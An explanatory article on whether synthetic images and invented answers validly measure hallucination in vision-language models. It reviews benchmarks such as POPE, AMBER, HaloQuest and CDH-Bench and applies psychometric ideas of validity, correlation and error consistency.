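# Validity of synthetic data for evaluating hallucination in multimodal models

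## What hallucination tests measure and how synthetic test items are made

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most have a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, a large language model that writes the answer, and a trained network that connects the two. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and help read medical scans. In this field, a hallucination is content in a model's answer that the image contradicts or does not support.

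A caption can contradict an image or make a claim the image doesn't support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls hallucinated objects "intrinsic" if they are wrong or definitely absent, and "extrinsic" if nobody can verify their presence from the image. For example, a dog in a caption of an empty kitchen is intrinsic, while milk inside a closed refrigerator is extrinsic and may even be there. Most tests stick to contradictions because researchers can record a definite answer for them in the answer key (the list of correct answers used to score a model).

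Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. Object hallucination means describing an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, when the photograph had no bench. Attribute hallucination means getting a property of an object in the image wrong, such as describing a dog as running when it is lying down. Relation hallucination means getting the relationship between objects in the image wrong, such as placing a cup to the right of a plate when it is on the left.

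The definitions of these categories vary between papers. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies a wrong count of objects as an object-level error, while the AMBER benchmark, described below, classifies it as an attribute error. Two tests that both report an "attribute" score may therefore be measuring different mistakes. The survey also has a separate category for errors of world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, but most of the tests discussed here leave these errors out.

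### Yes/no questions: POPE

The simplest way to test for object hallucination is to name an object and ask the model whether it is there. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, turned this into POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which became a standard benchmark. They built it from COCO, a large collection of photographs with human labels for 80 everyday classes of object. The construction goes like this:

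1. Pick 500 photographs at random from those with more than three labelled objects.
2. For each photograph, take three objects that the labels list and put each into a template such as "Is there a car in the image?" The correct answer is "yes".
3. Take three objects that the labels do not list and put them into the same template. The correct answer is "no".
4. Run the model on all six questions and compare its answers with the key.

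POPE exists in three versions, which differ only in how step 3 picks the absent objects. The "random" version picks them at random. The "popular" version picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from the photograph. The "adversarial" version picks the missing objects that most often appear with the objects in the photograph, so a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse gets a question about a mouse. Each version has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions. The photographs and the "yes" questions are the same in all three, so a difference in scores between versions is due to the choice of absent objects.

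Errors that models made unprompted gave that choice some support. When Li and colleagues had four models describe COCO photographs, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent COCO objects. In photographs with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables.

The effect on scores was large. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, had an accuracy of 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its performance on the "yes" questions barely changed, so nearly all of the loss was on absent objects. Its true negative rate (the share of questions about absent objects that a model correctly answers with "no") works out at about 84%, 69% and 55%. This rate is the most useful measure here. MultiModal-GPT, for example, answered "yes" to every question in the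 popular and adversarial versions, so its true negative rate was zero, but it still got 50% accuracy and an F1 score (POPE's main metric, which combines precision and recall) of 66.7.

The recipe is easy to apply to other photographs. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it on Pascal VOC, an older photograph collection with 20 object classes, to get 9,000 more questions. Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with the output of SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, so that POPE would work on photographs nobody had labelled. The ranking of the three models they re-tested mostly held. But the change of labels apparently lowered MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the adversarial version by almost nine points, from 71.4 to 62.7, which they attribute to the tool's finer-grained labels.

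### Counting errors in free descriptions: CHAIR and AMBER

People mostly ask these models for descriptions, and a description can go wrong in ways that no prepared question covers. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the metric that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, counts the unsupported objects in a caption. It has two variants:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

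The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of the three is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 0.33 and CHAIR_s for this caption is 1. A program automates the count by mapping the caption's words onto the 80 COCO classes through a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person") and checking them against both the COCO labels and captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because, with either one alone, the program counted correct objects as hallucinations. The labels cover only "dining table", while people write "table" for all sorts of tables, and the human captions leave out much of what is in the photograph.

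CHAIR's weakness is that its scores depend on how the request is worded. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images, and LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Some models also changed places in the ranking.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It uses 1,004 photographs, for which annotators recorded every visible object, its attributes, and whether pairs of objects touch (the only relation that AMBER covers). Models answer yes/no questions about all three and also describe each image freely. For the descriptions, AMBER reports CHAIR (the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated), the share of real objects that the model mentioned, and the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the 2023 comparison, hallucinated 4.6%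 of the objects it mentioned, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination.

If yes/no questions and free descriptions pick up different errors, that is a small validity problem. Li and colleagues checked this for two models and found that their answers were largely consistent with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned 5. However, the AMBER study found more hallucination under yes/no questions than in descriptions, which it attributed to question wording that misleads the model.

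### How current models do on simple visual questions

POPE no longer separates good models very well. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports that many open models score above 90% on both present and absent objects, and also identifies errors in POPE's labels. Newer tests therefore focus on simple questions that are still hard for models.

The most recent test is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on it, and the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it answered all four variants correctly on repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'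 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. Misjudged position, direction or path made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A wrong position is a relation error, and a wrong count is an object or attribute error, depending on the classification scheme. Not all of these errors are hallucinations in the sense of an invented object.

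Other tests from 2026 give much lower scores, on harder looking. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Both models have since had successors. An example closer to everyday use comes from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). It shows a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, with the question whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut. GPT 6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered, on all three attempts, that they hang slack. That is a plain attribute hallucination, on an ordinary photograph, by models that were new in October 2026. (Elorian presumably picked its examples because they are striking, so they say little about how often this happens.)

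### Four kinds of synthetic item

A synthetic test item has an image, question or answer that was generated, edited or invented for the test. By that definition, even POPE is partly synthetic, since a template produces its questions. Four kinds of synthetic item raise harder questions about validity.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generated from text | A written prompt | A new image | The writer of the prompt, or people who look at the result |
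| Edited photograph | A real photograph and an instruction to add, remove or change something | A near-copy with one known difference | The original labels plus the edit |
| Image optimised against a model | A target model, an image generator and an object to leave out | An image in which the target model reports the missing object | The assumption that the object is absent, plus a check |
| Invented wrong answer | A real photograph and a true fact about it | A false statement or a misleading question | The person or language model that invented the falsehood |

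**Generated images.** Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) built *HaloQuest*, a dataset of 7,748 questions with answers, 4,546 of them about generated images. They took these images from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion pictures rather than writing prompts themselves. They favoured pictures with many views and good ratings, and had annotators keep those that were unusual but still comprehensible. Crowdworkers then wrote two questions about each picture, one about a subtle detail and one that the picture cannot answer. A language model produced further questions from statements that people had marked as true or false, so the answer key depends on human judgements of the images.

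Using the image prompt as the answer key would take less work, but it would be riskier because image generators make mistakes. Chen and colleagues show a generator that produced pears for a prompt about peaches, and a triangular clock for a prompt that asked for an oval one. If the prompt is the answer key, a vision-language model that correctly answers "pears" is marked as hallucinating.

Some test items are edited photographs, which change one part of a real picture and leave the rest as it was. If an editor removes the mug from a photograph of a desk, the correct answer to "Is there a mug?" changes from "yes" to "no". The answer key is reliable only if the edit succeeds, because a leftover handle or shadow makes "no" debatable.

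To make **optimised images**, a search procedure adjusts the input to an image generator until the target model reports an object that the picture should not contain. The search favours pictures that resemble the object in some way, so a person or an automated check has to confirm that the object is absent.

A test item can pair an unedited photograph with an invented wrong answer. For a photograph of a dog lying down, AMBER's annotators recorded "lie" as the correct action and "run" as an incorrect one, which was then used in a question. They also listed objects that were absent from each image but that a model might well hallucinate.

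AMBER includes a list of objects that annotators expected models to imagine, which can be compared with the objects models actually hallucinate. Its Cog metric is the share of all the objects a model mentions that are on this list. Dividing Cog by CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, gives the share of a model's hallucinated objects that the annotators foresaw. This is approximate because both metrics are averages over descriptions. Using the figures that Wang and colleagues report, the share is about 83% for MiniGPT-4 (11.3 against 13.6), 57% for GPT-4V (2.6 against 4.6) and 23% for CogVLM (1.3 against 5.6). The annotators' guesses seem to fit some models well and others badly, and a test made only of such guesses would probably miss most of CogVLM's hallucinated objects.

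### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Papers in this field call very different things "adversarial", and the difference matters for what a failure rate means.

In POPE, "adversarial" describes a question designed to mislead. Each such question asks about an object that is absent from the image, chosen by a rule about which objects usually appear together. POPE uses the same rule for every model, and nobody checks beforehand whether any model fails on a given question.

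Some tests keep items because models failed on them. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models ranged from the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.5. HaloQuest used a looser filter, in which strong models answered the draft questions and annotators then dropped or rewrote any that looked too easy. This kind of selection helps a test reveal weaknesses, but the error rate doesn't estimate how often models err on questions of that type, because the questions that every model got right have been removed. The selection can also bias a ranking against the models used for filtering.

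The strongest sense covers images that a search procedure has optimised to make a particular model fail. That model's failure rate on these images is uninformative because its failure is guaranteed by design. The images can still be used to test whether other models fail on them too, and whether the same failure occurs with photographs.

### Why researchers use synthetic items, and the doubt about them

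Researchers use synthetic images partly to save labour, since COCO-style labels take a great deal of human work and a prompt takes a few seconds to write. Synthetic images also give them more control over content. An image editor can produce the same kitchen with and without a kettle, which a photographer cannot easily do. This control is weaker when the images come from a gallery, as HaloQuest's did. Synthetic images can also show scenes that rarely appear in photograph collections. Wang and colleagues made this argument for HaloQuest, pointing out that existing datasets draw mostly on COCO and Flickr and have limited variety.

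Contamination, the presence of test images or answers in a model's training data, is a serious problem for POPE in particular, because developers built much of the training data for early vision-language models from COCO. AMBER avoids the usual labelled training sets for this reason. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes how the problem has grown because training data now comes from the whole web and developers seldom disclose it, which leaves researchers to look for overlap after the fact. A newly generated image cannot be in training data collected before it was made, but this protection lasts only until somebody publishes the image, and HaloQuest's images were popular on public galleries before they became test items. To guard against contamination, Google kept 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private.

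These advantages don't establish whether a score on synthetic items reflects the mistakes a model makes on real images or mistakes caused by the items themselves. A model may fail on a generated picture because the scene is bizarre, or because the generator drew a smudge that could be a spoon, yet do well on photographs of kitchens. It may also pass a synthetic item because it is less likely to choose a wrong answer invented by an annotator than one it would generate itself.

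## What would make a synthetic test valid

The claim that a synthetic test measures "the same errors" as photographs can mean four things: that models fail equally often on both, that models rank in the same order on both, that a given model fails on the same items in both, or that the failures have the same cause. These are easily confused. For example, a researcher might show that models rank in the same order and then conclude, without further evidence, that their failures have the same cause.

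| Claim | Statistic | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | Difference between the two error rates | One model and two sets of items |
| Same order | Pearson or Spearman correlation across models | Many models and two sets of items |
| Same items | Cohen's kappa on errors | One model and matched pairs (a real and a synthetic image of the same content, with the same question) |
| Same cause | No single statistic | An experiment that changes the suspected cause |

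### Same rate and same order

If a model errs on 20% of photographs and 35% of generated images, the difference in rates is 15 percentage points. This difference is the relevant measure if the test is supposed to predict how often a model will hallucinate in use. But many people use these tests to choose between models, and for that it matters more whether the models rank in the same order on generated images as on photographs.

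Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if every model's error rate on the synthetic test goes up by 30 points. So two tests can correlate perfectly even if their error rates are very different. If three models err on 5%, 10% and 15% of photographs and on 40%, 50% and 60% of synthetic images, both correlations are 1.

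Models can have similar error rates on photographs and synthetic images but rank differently on the two. Suppose three models err on 9%, 10% and 11% of photographs and on 11%, 10% and 9% of synthetic images. No model's rate has changed by more than two points, but the order has reversed, and the linear and rank correlations are both −1. This can easily happen on a test like POPE, where many models now score above 90%.

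Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can also disagree, usually because of an outlier. Suppose four models have error rates of 5, 6, 7 and 40% on photographs and 7, 6, 5 and 40% on synthetic images. Pearson's correlation is 0.995, because the model with 40% errors dominates it. Spearman's is only 0.2, because the first and third models swap ranks. HaloQuest supports its use of generated images with a correlation between models' scores, and the interpretation of that correlation depends heavily on how spread out the scores are.

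### Same items

Two versions of a test can give a model the same score while it fails on entirely different items. To check this, researchers need to know how often the model is right on both members of a matched pair or wrong on both, and how often that would happen by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this in a neighbouring problem, comparing people with image-classification networks on the same pictures. They applied Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

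$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}} \qquad p_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p_obs is the observed agreement, and p_exp is the agreement expected by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means the failures coincide completely, and 0 means they overlap no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 matched pairs and is right on 80% of the items in both versions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed agreement is 0.76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The counts behind it look like this:

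| | Right on the synthetic image | Wrong on the synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the photograph | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong on the photograph | 12 | 8 |

Although agreement is 76%, 12 of the 20 failures on photographs do not occur on the synthetic versions. The other 8 occur on both, compared with 4 expected by chance alone. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa, when the two accuracies are equal, as the share of results that one side would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. In the example, copying a quarter of the results accounts for 5 of the shared failures, and chance accounts for the other 3.

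Correcting for chance agreement matters most when models are accurate. Two independent sets of answers that are each 95% correct agree on 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

Kappa, however, can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. If a model is right on 95% of photographs and 70% of synthetic images, kappa can reach only about 0.22, even if the model also fails on the synthetic version of every photograph it gets wrong. Kappa is also unstable when accuracy is near 100%. If the model gets every photograph right, kappa is 0 regardless of its accuracy on the synthetic images. Estimates of kappa are also noisy, even with hundreds of items. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend estimating the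 interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the items many times and recalculating kappa each time.

A model's answers can also vary between runs, so it may fail on slightly different items even when the photographs are the same. It is therefore better to compare the kappa between photographs and synthetic images with the kappa between two runs on the photographs than with 1.

### Same cause

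Even a kappa near 1 would not prove that the failures have the same cause. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Their analogy is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that produce identical output by different procedures.

A synthetic image test could match a real one in error rates, model ranking and failed items, and still be measuring bad editing. For example, a researcher might collect photographs of desks with no mug and make a synthetic partner for each by deleting the mug from a photograph of a similar desk. The model reports a mug in both, in the real photograph because desks usually have mugs and in the edited one because the editor left part of the handle behind. Clutter could make both errors more likely on the same items, since a mug is a more plausible guess on a cluttered desk and such a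 desk is also harder to edit cleanly.

A researcher can separate these explanations only by changing the suspected cause. If the researcher cleans up the leftover handle and the model stops reporting a mug, the editing caused the error. If the model still reports the mug, it becomes more plausible that the model is guessing from the desk, and the next step is to move the same objects to a setting where nobody expects a mug.

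Failures with the same cause can also occur at very different rates. A synthetic image may present the same misleading cue much more strongly, so that a model hallucinates 60% of the time instead of 5%. Such a test would be useless for estimating how often the model hallucinates but quite good for studying why. The four claims therefore don't form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it.

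### Validity and reliability in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality long before AI researchers did. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to support the interpretation of a test score, and most of them also apply to synthetic tests.

A test has content validity if its items are a sample of the situations the tester cares about. For a hallucination test, someone has to specify those situations. If they are the photographs that people upload to a chatbot and the questions they ask about them, then popular Midjourney pictures are not a sample of them. Yes/no questions about 80 classes of object in COCO are not a sample of them either, even though COCO's images are real photographs.

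A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. Cronbach and Meehl call this validity concurrent if both measurements are taken at about the same time and predictive if the criterion is measured later. A concurrent criterion for a synthetic test could be the number of hallucinations people find in the same models' descriptions of ordinary photographs. A predictive criterion could be the errors users report after a model is released.

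The criterion used to check a synthetic test may be no better than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Photograph benchmarks have flaws too, such as wrong labels and images that models saw in training. If a synthetic test correlates poorly with POPE, the fault may lie in the synthetic test, in POPE, or in the assumption that both measure a single tendency to hallucinate.

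A new test can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and now they trust thermometers more than their own sense of touch. A synthetic test could in principle become more trusted than the photographs researchers first checked it against. But thermometers gained that trust through consistent readings, regular results across materials and eventually a theory of heat, and synthetic hallucination tests have no comparable support yet.

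Cronbach and Meehl turn to construct validity when no criterion is fully adequate. Construct validity rests on many pieces of evidence about what produces the scores. A person can usually check whether a particular answer contradicts an image, but a model's general tendency to hallucinate, or its reliance on prior knowledge, is a construct in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. The claim about a shared cause is also about constructs.

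*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added two requirements. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with measures of other traits, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with one of them. A synthetic hallucination test's ranking of models should agree more with human checks of their photograph descriptions than with a mathematics exam. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so a high correlation with the human checks is weak evidence of validity without the comparison to the exam.

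They also place reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). By this standard, asking the same yes/no question about a photograph and a generated copy of it means using two quite similar methods. High agreement between them would suggest that the pictures are interchangeable, but both tests could share the same flaw.

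### What happens when researchers check AI benchmarks

*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to existing hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models. It measured reliability both by repeating each test with a different random seed and by rewording it. It reworded yes/no questions by negating them, which reversed the correct answer.

POPE's scores correlated at 0.9996 between repeated runs but at only 0.36 between the original and the negated questions. The correlations for AMBER's yes/no questions were about the same. One model, Qwen-VL-7B, answered "no" to almost all of the negated POPE questions, so its accuracy fell from 79% on the originals to 50%.

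This result is striking, but negation is an unfair kind of rewording. "No" is an ambiguous reply to a question like "Is there no car in the image?", and a model may recognize the objects correctly but misinterpret the question. The free descriptions are a fairer test. When Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP cut its average AMBER description from 81 words to 11, and its share of hallucinated objects fell from 8.5% to 3.1%. The correlation between the two wordings across all the models was 0.53. These are old models, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the figures help in interpreting correlations between real and synthetic images, since results on the same photographs can differ this much when only the prompt is reworded.

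Yan and colleagues defined validity more narrowly than the psychologists did. Their content validity is the share of sampled items with a correct answer key and the intended type of hallucination (84% for POPE). It doesn't measure whether the items represent the situations that matter. Their criterion validity compares a benchmark's automatic scores with human judgements of the same models' answers on that benchmark. POPE scores a high 0.96, but this mainly validates the grading. A benchmark could get a perfect score and still not predict hallucinations on any other image.

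Benchmarks often lack evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half (47.5%) generated synthetic examples to enlarge the benchmark, which Bean and colleagues warn can make the items less representative. They also recommend analyzing the errors. If a model's failures on a hallucination test are formatting slips or misread questions, the test is measuring something other than hallucination. This analysis is probably the easiest way for a benchmark's creators to collect evidence about what causes the failures.

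### Tests that agree because they share a format

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of what it is supposed to measure and how it measures it. Both affect the score. Two tests can therefore correlate because they share a method, an effect psychologists call shared-method variance.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, for example, scores depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. Classmates' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

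A simple model shows how large the effect can be. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses convergent and discriminant validity through latent factors, meaning unobserved quantities that drive the observed scores. Suppose that a model's score on a yes/no test depends on its tendency to hallucinate, H, and its tendency to say "yes", F, plus some noise:

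$$\text{score}_j = a_j H + b_j F + \text{noise}_j$$

If H and F are independent and all the variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.8 for both a photograph test and a synthetic one, the correlation is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Four fifths of this apparently excellent convergence comes from the format. If one of the tests is replaced with free descriptions, where b is 0 and a is still 0.4, the correlation drops to 0.16.

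Some multimodal models say "yes" too often. In *PhD*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models and GPT-4o on a large set of yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. GPT-4o said "yes" 46% of the time, while the open models ranged from 51% to 81%. Models that said "yes" more often tended to have lower overall scores (rank correlation −0.99).

Some of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so each wrong answer to a "no" question both lowers the score and raises the "yes" rate. If models differ mainly on the "no" questions, ranking them by score and by "yes" rate must give nearly opposite orders. The −0.99 therefore doesn't establish that the test measures only a tendency to answer "yes", but it does mean that this tendency can't be distinguished from a failure to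 see using yes/no scores alone.

Whether the habit should count as hallucination depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske observe that a trait one tester wants to measure can be a nuisance to another. A user who asks whether a scan shows a fracture and gets a false "yes" has a problem whatever the reason. The same habit may do no harm when a model writes a caption, because nobody has suggested a fracture.

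Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for similar effects in 56 capability and safety benchmarks with 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as those for the same concept. Model rankings on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

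Validating a test that uses synthetic images requires varying the question format as well as the image source. A researcher could compare yes/no answers about synthetic images with free descriptions of photographs, and also with yes/no answers on an unrelated subject, such as facts in a text. If results on the synthetic test agree more with those on the text questions than with those on the photograph descriptions, they mostly reflect the question format.

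### Images that defy common sense

Some synthetic tests deliberately show things that people rarely or never photograph. Without matching real images, researchers cannot test whether a model responds the same way to synthetic and real versions of an item, and there is no obvious set of real images for comparing error rates. The argument for these tests is that they can help identify what causes a model's answer. When a model calls a banana in an ordinary photograph yellow, the answer may come from the image or from a learned association between bananas and yellow. If the banana is blue, these two sources lead to different answers.

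PhD includes 750 images of this kind. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions such as "a car with square wheels", then used two image generators, Doubao and DALL-E 3, to draw them. Each image has one question about what it shows (does the car have square wheels?) and one about the ordinary version (does it have round wheels?).

If prior knowledge were the main source of error, we would expect models to score lower on these pictures than on the dataset's everyday COCO photographs. Some models scored higher instead. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.53 on the odd images and 0.44 on the photographs. Qwen-VL scored lower on the odd images for objects (0.68 against 0.78) and counting (0.48 against 0.61), but higher for position (0.71 against 0.67).

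The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the questions differ too. For the photographs, Liu and colleagues used an image-matching model to pick a wrong answer that fitted the picture well, such as "red" for a black motorcycle in front of a red bus. For the odd images, the wrong answer is the common-sense one. Some of these items also look doubtful. One shows books in a swimming pool and asks whether there is water in the pool, with "no" as the intended answer.

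*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. It contains 300 pairs of generated images. Each pair has an odd picture and a normal one that otherwise match as closely as possible, and models are tested with the same question on both. Both pictures are synthetic, so the use of a generator can't by itself explain a difference in accuracy. The benchmark also records which wrong answer a model picks. For a chicken with six wings, the options are two, four, six and eight. A model that miscounts should tend to pick four or eight, so a model that answers "two" is probably relying on what it learned about ordinary chickens. Random errors would fall on the common-sense option a third of the time, which is the baseline for judging how often models choose it.

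This is the strongest case for isolating prior knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a failure to see the wings. Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that success on the normal picture and failure on the odd one is best explained by a prior that overrides the visual evidence. However, a model that can't make out the wings and always guesses two would produce the same pattern, so success on the normal picture doesn't show that a model can count wings. A control without any expected number, such as six sticks attached to a ball, would help to distinguish a model that can't see the parts from one whose prior overrides what it sees. *CDH-Bench* also describes its target as different from ordinary object hallucination, so even a perfect result on these pairs wouldn't validate them as a substitute for POPE.

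### Videos that break physics

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoHallu*, extend the idea to video. Five experts wrote 141 prompts, and seven video generators used them to produce 987 clips. Experts then wrote 3,233 questions and answers about the clips. In one clip, a watermelon explodes when shot and then returns intact. The conference version of *VideoHallu* calls such scenes negative controls and argues that a model with true visual understanding should do about equally well on possible and impossible events.

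Some wrong answers do suggest that the models relied on prior knowledge. When asked about a clip of a falling feather and rock, one model described a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle, which the clip did not show. Another suggested that the watermelon was intact because the bullet had missed.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best of the 20 models in the original comparison, got 51.4% of the answers right. It scored only 54.6% on counting objects and 60.1% on properties such as colour and shape, not far above its 51.1% on the physics of motion. If broken physics were the main difficulty, we would expect a larger gap. Models may be struggling with objects that warp and flicker, or with adversarial questions, since the experts looked for places where models and people disagreed. Some questions also ask a model to notice or explain an anomaly, and a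 model that misses one has not necessarily described something false.

Real footage of improbable things could settle part of this question. Some people have six fingers, and some houses are built upside down. A film of an exploding watermelon, played backwards, shows the fruit reassembling itself without a generator's artefacts. If models fail on this footage in the same way as on the synthetic versions, there is a much stronger case that the synthetic versions measure reliance on prior knowledge.

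## Comparing many models' scores on synthetic and real images

To find out whether models rank the same on synthetic images as on photographs, researchers can test many models on both. They give each model one score on a synthetic set and one on a real set, then calculate the correlation between the two scores across models. This design takes little work because the two sets don't have to show the same scenes.

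In the best-known result, from HaloQuest (2024), Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on its generated images and on its photographs. They took this as a sign that synthetic images can measure models accurately. *Dysca* (2024), a benchmark of 617,000 automatically generated items on 20 perception tasks, made a similar claim based on a strong correlation between its ranking of models and the rankings from benchmarks without synthetic images.

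Such a correlation is evidence only about the order of models, not about their error rates or the items they fail on.

### How HaloQuest compared the two kinds of image

HaloQuest's photographs began as a random sample from Open Images, a large public collection, and annotators then filtered them by the same criteria as the generated pictures. The test set has 608 questions about 375 images, with 391 questions on generated images and 217 on photographs. There are three types of question:

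- 304 have a false premise, such as asking for the colour of a dog's collar when the dog has no collar. The correct answer rejects the premise.
- 183 are visually challenging, which means they involve counting, position or partly hidden objects.
- 121 have insufficient context, so the correct answer is that the image doesn't settle the matter.

The first and third types invite a hallucination directly. A wrong answer to the second type may be a hallucination or just a miscount.

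Wang and colleagues used the same process to write questions and the same filter to remove easy ones for both synthetic and real images. They also tested GPT-4 and an older model called BLIP2, which produced the captions behind some of the questions.

Sixteen models answered in their own words without any training on HaloQuest, and people graded the answers (an automatic grader gave similar results). These are some of the scores:

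| Model | Correct on generated images (%) | Correct on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| BEiT-3 | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| InstructBLIP (12B) | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| BLIP2 (12B) | 24.8 | 14.3 |
| MiniGPT4 (13B) | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Open-Flamingo (3B) | 7.4 | 6.0 |

Fourteen of the sixteen models did better on the generated images. The thirteen open models averaged 18.3% on them and 13.1% on the photographs.

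### Why a wide range of models raises the correlation

Suppose that a model's score on each set is its general ability A plus a component specific to that set, and that this component has the same variance σ² in both sets and is unrelated to anything else. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \sigma^2}$$

If the set-specific component has a standard deviation of 5 points, r is 0.5 when the models' abilities also have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.96 when their abilities have a standard deviation of 25 points. A model's scores on the two tests typically differ by the same amount in both cases.

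The same thing happens with text benchmarks. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared small samples of a benchmark's questions with the full benchmark and found that the two agreed more about models that were further apart in performance.

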